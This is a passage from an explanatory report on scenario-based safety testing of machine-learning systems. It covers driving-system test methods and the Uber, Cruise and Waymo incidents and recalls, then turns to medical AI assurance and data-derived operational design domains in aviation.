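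Naming the groups in advance can also make a result look better than it is. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) used risk groups, such as small or partly hidden pedestrians, to choose 200 of 1,000 driving images to inspect closely. The detector had missed someone in a risky condition in 98.5% of the chosen images, compared with 34.0% of images chosen at random. However, an image counted only if it belonged to a risk group, and only 366 of the 1,000 did, so random selection could be expected to score at most about 37%. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the chosen images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). The method was good at finding the named conditions, but this experiment doesn't show that the detector performed worse in them.

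### Starting from gaps in the data

In Sahu and Carlan's process, testers look for what the test data lack. They choose a measure of data quality, such as how many pairs of labels occur together, and add data where the existing data fall short. They then run the model again and treat a drop in performance as a sign of weakness. They can repeat the process with another measure.

A model that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of the signs in the original data and 32.6% after artificial snow was added. A second model marks railway track in images. Its test data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but fog was not one of the weather labels. With artificial fog, the model's score for how well the areas it marks overlap with the true ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

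The near-complete coverage did not reveal the problem with fog, which the researchers found because they thought of adding fog. The size of the drop is also somewhat uncertain, because the fog was artificial and a model may struggle with fog that looks unrealistic. There is more doubt about another test, in which the researchers altered the stop-sign images to produce patterns of network activity missing from the original data. The model missed 98.33% of the signs, but the researchers did not show that such images could occur on a road.

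### An estimate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate performance separately for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. If a detector finds $r$ pedestrians and misses $s$ in one situation, the estimated share it finds, $E$, and the uncertainty, $u$, are:

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The uncertainty shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates. If the weather is unclear, the method divides each observation among the situations in proportion to their probability. These are some of the results for a detector tested on 10,000 driving images:

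| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog doesn't show in the pooled figure. That result comes from only 22 pedestrians, and under the method's assumptions the true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 44%. Even 44% is well below 65%, so engineers have good reason to collect more data in fog or keep the car out of it.

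The calculation treats every pedestrian in a situation as an independent trial with the same chance of detection. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. If the people carrying large objects in the worked example were spread evenly across all weather and lighting conditions, every row of the table would show a miss rate of about 1%, and more data would only make the estimates look more certain. Adding a variable for carried objects would help but leave less data for each situation.

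In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive the conditions from a hazard analysis and combine them in a network of probabilities, using automated parking as their example. The hazard analysis gives a better reason for choosing each condition.

### What retraining changes

Developers may retrain a model to fix a failure or to add new data. Retraining can adjust all of the model's parameters together, so extra examples of snow may also change how it responds to a person with an umbrella. Such side effects are harder to trace than those in conventional software, where a programmer who changes one branch can find which other parts of the program depend on it.

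D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers on identical data with independent random seeds. All were about equally accurate, but pairs of them gave different answers for 16% of the standard test images. At most one answer can be right when two differ, so each classifier in a pair could be wrong on up to 8% of the test images where the other was right. That is as much as a tenth of the other classifier's correct answers. The true share is lower, because sometimes both were wrong in different ways. A real update may change the data but start from the old network, so it could alter more answers or fewer.

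An update can also improve a model's average performance while making it worse on a subgroup. In the worked example, the overall miss rate could fall from 1% to 0.8% while the subgroup's miss rate rises from 30% to 35%. The subgroup would then account for 0.7 of the 0.8 percentage points.

Developers therefore need to rerun the whole scenario set after retraining. If the old version failed ten of 1,000 scenarios, rerunning those ten shows whether retraining fixed those failures, but the new version may fail some of the other 990. Developers also need to search for failures again, because earlier searches concentrated on the old version's weaknesses. They need to restart estimates like those in CUBICS too, because the method gives old observations the same weight as new ones.

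Developers need to test a repaired failure in a new place. If they add footage of the crossing where the car failed to the training data, the car may pass there because the model has memorized the street. In Poh and colleagues' study, training at the test location raised DiffusionDrive's score about as much as training on the test scene itself.

Developers can also train several copies of a model and test each one to see whether a failure depends on chance. If they release the copy that passes the most scenarios, its score on that set will tend to be too high, because they used the set to choose it. They need to test it on other scenarios to find out how good it is.

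## What do accidents and recalls show about missing scenarios?

Public roads supply scenarios that no developer chose. When one of them ends in a death or a recall, official documents often describe it in more detail than companies publish about their own tests. Outsiders can then ask why testing didn't prevent it. There are four main possibilities, and each needs different evidence:

| Omission | What it means | Evidence that would establish it |
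|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody had put the scenario in the set | The scenario set as it stood before release |
| Too coarse | The set included the scenario but not the variation that caused the failure | The set, with the values that testers used |
| Tested and failed | The system failed in testing and the company used it anyway | Test results and the release decision |
| Fixed without success | The company changed the system, and the scenario went wrong again | Events after the fix, and their causes |

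Companies rarely publish the evidence for the first three. Recall filings describe a defect and its remedy, but the ones discussed here don't list the tests the company had run. In most cases, the system's design is the best available clue.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the software interpreted her:

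| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
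| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's test car first detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away. At 44 mph (71 km/h), it needed about 28 metres to stop with the hardest braking Uber allowed the software, 7 m/s². It had ample room to stop, but it didn't predict that she would cross.

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned some objects a likely goal, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, but it assigned none to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one, and it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification.

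This kind of crossing was well within the operational design domain (ODD). Uber tested in towns, by day and by night, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, so it had both the scenario and the equipment to stage it.

It is unclear from the record whether Uber ever ran the same test on the software. If it did, the software might have passed, because a dummy without a bicycle is probably easier to classify consistently than one with a bicycle. The scenario was missing from the design, and the tests either left it out or defined it too coarsely.

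The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to step in. But the software gave no alert at the start of that second, and the operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

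Operational scenarios include the people who use a system, so the set should also have included a distracted operator. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

Volvo and Uber each ran simulations to see what might have prevented the crash. Volvo, which built the car, tested its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off when it was driving. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which kept an object's history after reclassifying it and could account for people crossing anywhere. The simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

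Volvo tested variations, so its result is more informative than a single replay. But it assumed ideal sensors, so it didn't test whether the car would have struggled to classify the pedestrian. Uber's result is good evidence that the company fixed this particular sequence, but weaker evidence that its system would handle other pedestrians with other objects.

### Harm after the first impact

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from two technical and legal reports that Cruise commissioned.

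Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them. But the software didn't consider collisions between other road users. It lost track of her about a second after the other car struck her. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead, braking immediately would have avoided hitting her, but the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. It wrongly registered a side impact and, a twentieth of a second after stopping, began to pull over.

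Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems. According to the report, a collision-detection subsystem used details such as the location and apparent severity of the impact to determine whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. Cruise had therefore thought about what the car should do after a collision, but the design seems to have been too coarse, because the subsystem failed to distinguish a person trapped under the car from a side impact.

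Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. Analysts can find the hazard without imagining the full chain of events, which was unusual. Following the SACE pattern, they could write that the car has just stopped after a collision, a person is underneath it, and the car moves off. The events in this crash are one of many ways a person could end up there.

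A test also has to run long enough to include that decision. A simulation that ends at the first collision would record a failure but never reach the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. The public record doesn't show what Cruise had tested. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, did not review the company's safety processes.

Descriptions of the scenario differ even after the accident. In its recall filing, Cruise described a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Koopman points out that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran over her. Tests with people lying in the road would miss the scenario Koopman describes. Cruise wrote that its updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but the company has since closed, so driving on public roads can't show how well the update handled other collisions.

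### The stopped school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. This scenario was clearly foreseeable, and it even appeared on the tablet in Uber's test cars as an example of an event for operators to record.

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. On 22 September, in what Waymo later identified as the first known event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

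Video from Atlanta then showed a robotaxi driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In Austin, the school district had recorded 19 violations by late November. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the robotaxi and was still in the road when it passed the bus, according to a district letter quoted by NPR (2025).

Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature meant to stop its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was in the way and should move. The feature was older than the August release, but the new prediction method made it misfire. Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall for 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the correction.

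Waymo reported no collisions and argued that the sensors and software for avoiding people were still fully working as the cars passed the buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company also believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this scenario.

The violations continued. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on the other side of an undivided road. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

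These events suggest several variations that a test named "stop for a school bus" could leave out:

| What the test needs to include | What happened on the road |
|---|---|
| Enough time for the bus to finish loading and retract its stop arm | The car slowed or stopped, then moved too early |
| A car that seems to be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle | The software gave priority to getting out of the way |
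| Other vehicles ignoring the bus | Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January |
| A wrong answer from remote assistance | The car had stopped correctly and then followed the agent's answer |

A run that ended when the car stopped would have passed in all of these cases. Waymo may have had longer tests that lacked the right traffic, or it may have missed a failure after the August release. Its filing shows that an update introduced the behaviour, but not whether either of these happened.

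On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

The scenario was therefore "fixed without success", but the November update may have fully corrected the original fault. In January, the car stopped and waited, and a person gave it the wrong answer, a different cause that the update could have left in place. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

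The word "most" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and almost 51 more passed before the query opened. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second. Most would have happened after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from five a week to about 1.2. At a constant rate, about 86% of incidents would have happened after the fix. School holidays and changes in fleet size also complicate the comparison.

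Only NHTSA and Waymo can do the real calculation, because the regulator marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging but doesn't rule out further incidents, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket.

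### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Roadworks are just as foreseeable, and the six-layer model has a layer for temporary changes to the road. Yet on 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

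Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems and says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be inside one.

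The April measures didn't prevent the problem in May, although the situations differed. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at the ramp, while in the Bay Area they were already on the freeway and passed between cones. A single entry for "closed freeway" in a scenario set would not distinguish between them. Waymo did not disclose in its filing whether it had tested either version, so the cases could reflect a missing scenario, one defined too broadly, or a failure that nobody noticed.

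The 13 events fell on only three dates, and such clustering makes estimates of unlisted scenarios too low. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same roadworks. A fleet could drive for weeks without encountering such a closure and then fail several times in one night.

Flooding led to a separate recall of 3,791 systems. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop".

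In this case the designers had evidently considered flooding, since the car could detect dangerous water, but the decision that followed was faulty. The problem was limited to faster roads, which suggests that the design, and perhaps the tests, handled flooding on slower streets better. If so, the flooding scenario was included but defined too coarsely, because it left out road speed.

Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might be flooded. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy. Such a restriction can protect people before engineers understand the fault, but only if the company can predict where the floods will be.

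### When two sensible rules conflict

In several of these cases, the software followed a rule that is useful in other situations. Uber's car held back from braking to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Cruise's robotaxi pulled over because a stopped car can obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars moved away from school buses to avoid blocking them, and may have entered construction zones while avoiding other hazards.

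A list organised by objects, such as "school bus" or "roadworks", can easily leave out these conflicts. A grid of speeds, distances and weather can too, because it varies the surroundings without controlling which of the car's rules apply at the same time. Analysts could also list the rules and, for each pair, look for a scenario in which the two require conflicting actions. Twenty rules give 190 pairs, which a team could review by hand. Many pairs would never conflict, but "stay still for the bus" and "don't block the bus" clearly could.

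This method would give analysts a reason to write the longer, more awkward version of a scenario that a car appears to handle well. It would not have found everything. The January school-bus violation began when a person gave a wrong answer, and Uber's software had no rule for someone crossing where she did.

### A good average and a serious gap

The company that issued three of these recalls reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Earlier research using two different designs reached similar conclusions.

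The first design compares crash rates. Researchers count the crashes that Waymo reports to NHTSA, as US rules require, and divide them by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. They compare this rate with the rate for human drivers, adjusting for differences such as road type and for crashes that people don't report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two such studies by Kusano and colleagues. In the earlier study, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

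The second design uses insurance claims, which don't depend on the police recording a crash. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These are liability claims, so they measure only the harm for which others sought payment.

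Neither design would detect the school-bus violations, because Waymo reported no collisions from them. A car could repeatedly pass loading school buses illegally without changing its crash rate, as long as no child stepped into its path.

Even if some of those violations had injured children, the average would have changed little. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,030. Ten more, each involving a child beside a school bus, would have raised Waymo's total to 195 and lowered its reduction relative to human drivers from 82% to 81%.

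Average crash rates still matter when deciding what to do about a gap. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. On the company's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. If people drove those miles instead, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevented. This reasoning depends on Waymo's average advantage holding at the hours and on the streets where the violations occurred.

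It also applies only when the choice is between running the whole service and stopping it. In other cases, Waymo could restrict the service instead, such as by keeping cars off freeways or away from possible floods. A good crash record is a reason to keep the cars on the road while engineers work on a fault, but it doesn't make the fault acceptable if they can correct it.

### Which incidents become known

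The number of incidents recorded in a city depends on how closely people were watching as well as how the cars behaved. According to Education Week (2026), Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, and the district reported the violations to the police. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and recorded none.

The counts also differ by source. Austin's district had documented 23 violations by January 2026, while Waymo's December filing listed 12 citations related to the defect. These figures measure different things over different periods, so the gap between them is not good evidence that the problem doubled or that either side was hiding something.

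NHTSA's investigation of Cruise shows that a company can have records of many more incidents than the public knows about. NHTSA opened the investigation after two crash reports and two public reports of robotaxis encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. Cruise then identified 2,759 reports about avoiding pedestrians or the car's general behaviour after a collision, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision. The other conflicts could be the basis for many test scenarios, but outsiders had seen almost none of them.

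A company's first account of an accident can omit the part most useful for writing test scenarios. Cruise's leaders acknowledged that in their initial meetings with regulators they hadn't explained that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They had planned to let a video show it, but connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. An analyst with only that account would have written a scenario about an unavoidable collision and left out the manoeuvre that followed.

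Incident rates calculated from these databases can also be unreliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates 1.67 incidents involving self-driving cars per million miles. But the incidents come from several places and include near misses, while the mileage comes only from California. Incidents per month rose very slightly, and incidents per mile fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically significant, so the data can't show whether the cars became safer.

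A scenario set built from past incidents can miss the situation that later causes a death. In the 18 months before the death in Tempe, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, according to the company's records. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car, usually from behind. Only two involved pedestrians, and in both cases the pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. A team that built its scenario set from those records would have tested rear-end collisions thoroughly but had no reason to include a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle, as the woman killed in Tempe was doing.

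## How are scenario sets defined in medicine, aviation and space?

A driving scenario usually lasts seconds, and the car determines most of what happens. A medical scenario can last for months and involve several people, any of whom can correct a model's error or make it worse. In aviation and space, fewer people can usually intervene between a system's output and its effect, but developers may struggle to describe the conditions the system will operate in.

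### The clinical pathway as a scenario

The NHS, England's public health service, has published a supplement to AMLAS for manufacturers. The supplement, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, defines the operating environment as the clinical pathway, the route a patient takes through testing, diagnosis and treatment. It defines operational scenarios as "specific healthcare use cases". That wording is too broad for a test, because a use case such as "refer patients with retinal disease" covers both a blurred scan and a missing referral.

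NHS Digital treats a pathway as a combination of technology, health professionals and information, any of which can cause a hazard. It therefore recommends that clinicians help describe the scenarios and judge whether the system meets its safety requirements in clinical practice. It also recommends setting requirements for human factors such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly.

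In one medical case, AMLAS was used on the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's advice could lead to them. An engineer working alone could vary a patient's blood pressure in a simulator, but might not know which dose changes were dangerous.

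### Three patients at the optometrist

Hawkins and colleagues use retinal disease as a medical example in AMLAS. The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers at the back of the eye, and recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist. Many high-street optometrists now have OCT scanners but can find the scans hard to interpret, according to LOCSU's *Advice and Refer Case Study* (2025). If an optometrist used the system, a scenario set might include these three patients:

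| | Clear scan, urgent disease | Unusable scan | Advice that conflicts with symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | A 70-year-old with no symptoms | A patient who can't keep still | A 45-year-old whose vision has suddenly become distorted |
| Device | A familiar scanner | A familiar scanner, with severe artefacts in the image | A scanner with newly updated software |
| Model's output | Urgent referral (correct) | No disease (unsupported) | Routine referral (wrong) |
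| Who reads it | An optometrist who saw nothing wrong | An optometrist running late | An optometrist who suspected urgent disease |
| What should happen next | The optometrist refers the patient, and the hospital sees them in time | The optometrist rejects the result and repeats the scan, or refers the patient | The optometrist refers the patient urgently because of the symptoms |
| How it could go wrong | The referral sits unread | The patient goes home reassured | The optometrist defers to the model |

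The first patient's case would pass a test of the model alone, even if the hospital never opened the referral. For the second patient's case, testers need a rule for rejecting scans. Under British guidance for a different setting, *Optical coherence tomography (OCT) in diabetic eye screening (DES) surveillance clinics*, a scan is inadequate if, for example, its signal is so weak that the grader can't identify major features.

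Who gets a scan also depends on money. LOCSU notes that NHS funding for sight tests doesn't cover OCT, so people who can pay privately may get advice sooner. A scenario set based on optometrists' existing scans would probably under-represent people who can't pay. If the NHS began to fund the scans, the mix of patients could change even if the model and the scanner stayed the same.

Staff can also take a system outside its ODD by using it on patients it wasn't intended for. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, has one appendix on misdiagnosis in children when hospitals apply AI outside its intended use and another on the effects of software and scanner updates. Both situations would be useful additions to the scenario set.

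Suppose an urgent patient gets timely care only if the scan is usable, the model's advice is correct, the optometrist follows it and the hospital acts in time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 81% of urgent patients get timely care. Improving the model to 99% raises that to only 85%.

Researchers can study the model and the pathway separately. In a study registered with ISRCTN, a trial registry, researchers planned to run a retinal algorithm on scans from high-street optometrists and check its referral advice. This design measures the model's accuracy, but not what an optometrist does after seeing the advice. *The HERMES Study* (2023), a protocol from Moorfields Eye Hospital, combines a diagnostic accuracy study with a randomised trial of a referral pathway designed to be ready for AI.

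### A correct result with an incomplete map

Paige Prostate helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. It labels each digitised slide as suspicious or not, and marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer. It also grades and measures any tumour, and produces a tissue map that fades out the areas it classifies as harmless. The pathologist makes the diagnosis.

Paterson and colleagues write that deployment revealed hazards "not identified during the design stages". In one example, the software correctly flags a slide as positive but leaves part of the tumour out of the tissue map. The original study supports a slightly weaker claim.

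Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, examined how three NHS hospitals used the software, with one hospital as their main example. They drew the clinical workflow and applied five guidewords to each flow of information: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. They found eight hazards. Under "omission", the software fails to flag a cancerous slide, and under "late", a result is delayed. Five hazards fall under "incorrect". In these, the software correctly flags a slide but gets something else wrong, such as when its map is incomplete.

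The team therefore identified the incomplete map through analysis, and none of their patient examples shows one. The developers' hazard log already covered the hazard in part, but its entry for false measurement or grading of cancer was too general, and the deployment study made it more specific.

Testers can stage the more specific version. For instance, a biopsy core might break into fragments, which Jia and colleagues list as a possible cause of an incomplete map. The software flags the slide but fades out a fragment that contains cancer, and the test shows whether the pathologist still examines that fragment.

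The team rated this risk as minor because they judged it unlikely and its harm small, but they may have underestimated the harm. The software uses the map to calculate the tumour's length and the share of each tissue pattern, and the grade depends partly on which pattern is most common. An incomplete map could therefore contribute to a wrong grade, which the team considered more harmful. Their risk matrix would still rate the risk as minor if the event was rare, but they had no counts to show that it was.

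The map began as a safeguard. In an earlier study without it, the software correctly flagged a slide but marked a harmless spot, and a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. The map lets a pathologist see other suspicious areas. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the marked spot was also harmless, but the map highlighted the tumour, which was 0.6 mm long, along with some healthy tissue. The map reduced one risk but introduced new possible errors, so testers needed new scenarios for it.

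The hospital's computer systems created another hazard. To keep patients' identities from the software, the hospital removed them before sending the slides and had to match the results to patients afterwards. A mismatch could give a pathologist another patient's result. The hospital's IT staff reduced this risk by creating a unique link for each patient. The three hospitals each connected the software differently, so a scenario set from one might miss a failure at another.

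### How the software changed the pathologists

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,613 cases at three NHS hospitals, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. In one phase, pathologists at two hospitals completed and locked each diagnosis before looking at the software's output. They then changed 21 of 386 diagnoses or grades (5.4%). Hospital panels judged that five of the changes could have affected treatment.

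One of the five changed from benign to cancer. The pathologist had already noticed the tiny area and considered ordering an extra stain to check it, but waited to see what the software would show. The software's availability had therefore affected the diagnosis before anyone looked at its output. A scenario that treats the pathologist as a safeguard whose behavior doesn't change when the software is available would miss this effect.

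In the final phase, pathologists could consult the software from the start. Compared with the period before AI, the odds that a case needed extra stains fell by 50%, 57% and 67% at the three hospitals. Browning and colleagues attribute this to greater certainty, which would save time and money. But Jia and colleagues list those stains as a safeguard against missed cancers and false alarms. If pathologists skip a stain because the software is confidently wrong, they lose one of the checks that could catch its error.

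The final phase can't show how often that happened, because the researchers compared the software's results with the diagnosis the pathologist made using it, and nobody had to resolve disagreements. A cancer missed by both would count as a correct negative. Establishing the effect on patients would take five to ten years of follow-up.

The title of the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) overstates the evidence on long-term safety. The study does give good evidence that the software can work in busy hospitals and that it changes what pathologists do.

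### Aviation starts with numbers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the ODD to decide what data a learned component needs. Under its guidance, developers define the component's operating conditions as parameters with ranges and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system will fly. The data must be complete and representative across those conditions. If the ODD extends to 40,000 feet and the data stop at 30,000, the developer has to fill the gap or narrow the ODD.

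EASA published Issue 2 of this guidance in April 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026. Christensen, Köster and colleagues base *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) mainly on Issue 2. They point out that the range of each parameter is often easy to state, but the relationships between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance. For example, a safe landing speed depends on the weather. A simple list of ranges also allows combinations that no aircraft could fly.

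Their method, first published in January 2026, derives the ODD from recorded data instead. Each record is a point $x_i$ with one coordinate per parameter, such as the height difference between two aircraft. After removing duplicates, the program places a bell-shaped function around each of the $N$ remaining points and combines them into a score, called affinity, between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

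If two records give a new point scores of 0.6 and 0.5, its affinity is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A point close to many records can therefore have a high affinity even if no single record gives it a high score.

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of each bell. Its diagonal entry for parameter $k$ is:

$$\sigma_{kk}^{(i)}=(\kappa-\lambda)\,e^{-d_{ik}/\tilde d}+\lambda, \qquad \kappa=\tilde d^{\,2}\ln N$$

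Here $d_{ik}$ is the distance to the nearest other record along that parameter, $\tilde d$ is the median distance between nearest neighbours, and $\lambda$ is a tiny minimum. Records in crowded areas get wide bells that bridge the gaps between them, while an isolated record gets a narrow one, so a single odd measurement adds little to the ODD.

Engineers can also label some records as outside the ODD. If any of these records scores above a set limit, the program shrinks the bell that contributes most to that record's score, and repeats this until they all score below the limit.

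Finally, the program sets a cut-off for membership by scoring a set of valid records that it held back earlier. If there are 999 of them and the program is allowed to wrongly exclude 10% of valid conditions, the cut-off is the 100th-lowest score. A future valid record then has at most a 10% chance of being excluded, provided it comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones.

### Half the sky left out

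In the revised version of their paper, Christensen and colleagues apply the method to two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One gives vertical advice and the other horizontal. Experts had already defined the ODD for both, so the researchers could compare it with the version derived from data, using a million test points for each part:

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Records used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
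| Test points inside the experts' ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted points that were inside it | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of the points inside it that the method accepted, with a 10% allowance | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method accepted very little that the experts had excluded, but it left out about 41% of the valid points in one case and 54% in the other. These shares can exceed the 10% allowance because the allowance applies to conditions like those in the records, and the test points were spread much more widely, including over parts of the experts' ODD that no record had reached.

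The method was much better at leaving holes in the ODD than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. To test this, the researchers excluded encounters in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of test points from this region. The researchers' method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once they had labelled records from the region as outside the ODD. This only tested the geometry, since a real collision-avoidance system would presumably need to work in those encounters.

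Neither comparison shows that the system gives safe advice inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an ODD derived from records includes any dangerous conditions that were recorded and omits valid ones that weren't. In the data that Stefani and colleagues used for a similar system, the other aircraft always flew level. An ODD derived from that data would leave out climbing and descending aircraft, however common they are in real traffic.

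Using such an ODD to check whether the data are complete could also be circular. The program draws the boundary around the data, so the data will seem to fill it well. Engineers still need an independent description of where the aircraft will fly. They could compare it with the derived ODD to find which data to collect and which scenarios to add, and this seems the best use of the method. The affinity score could also warn a crew that the system is approaching conditions it has no records for.

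### A fire seen from orbit

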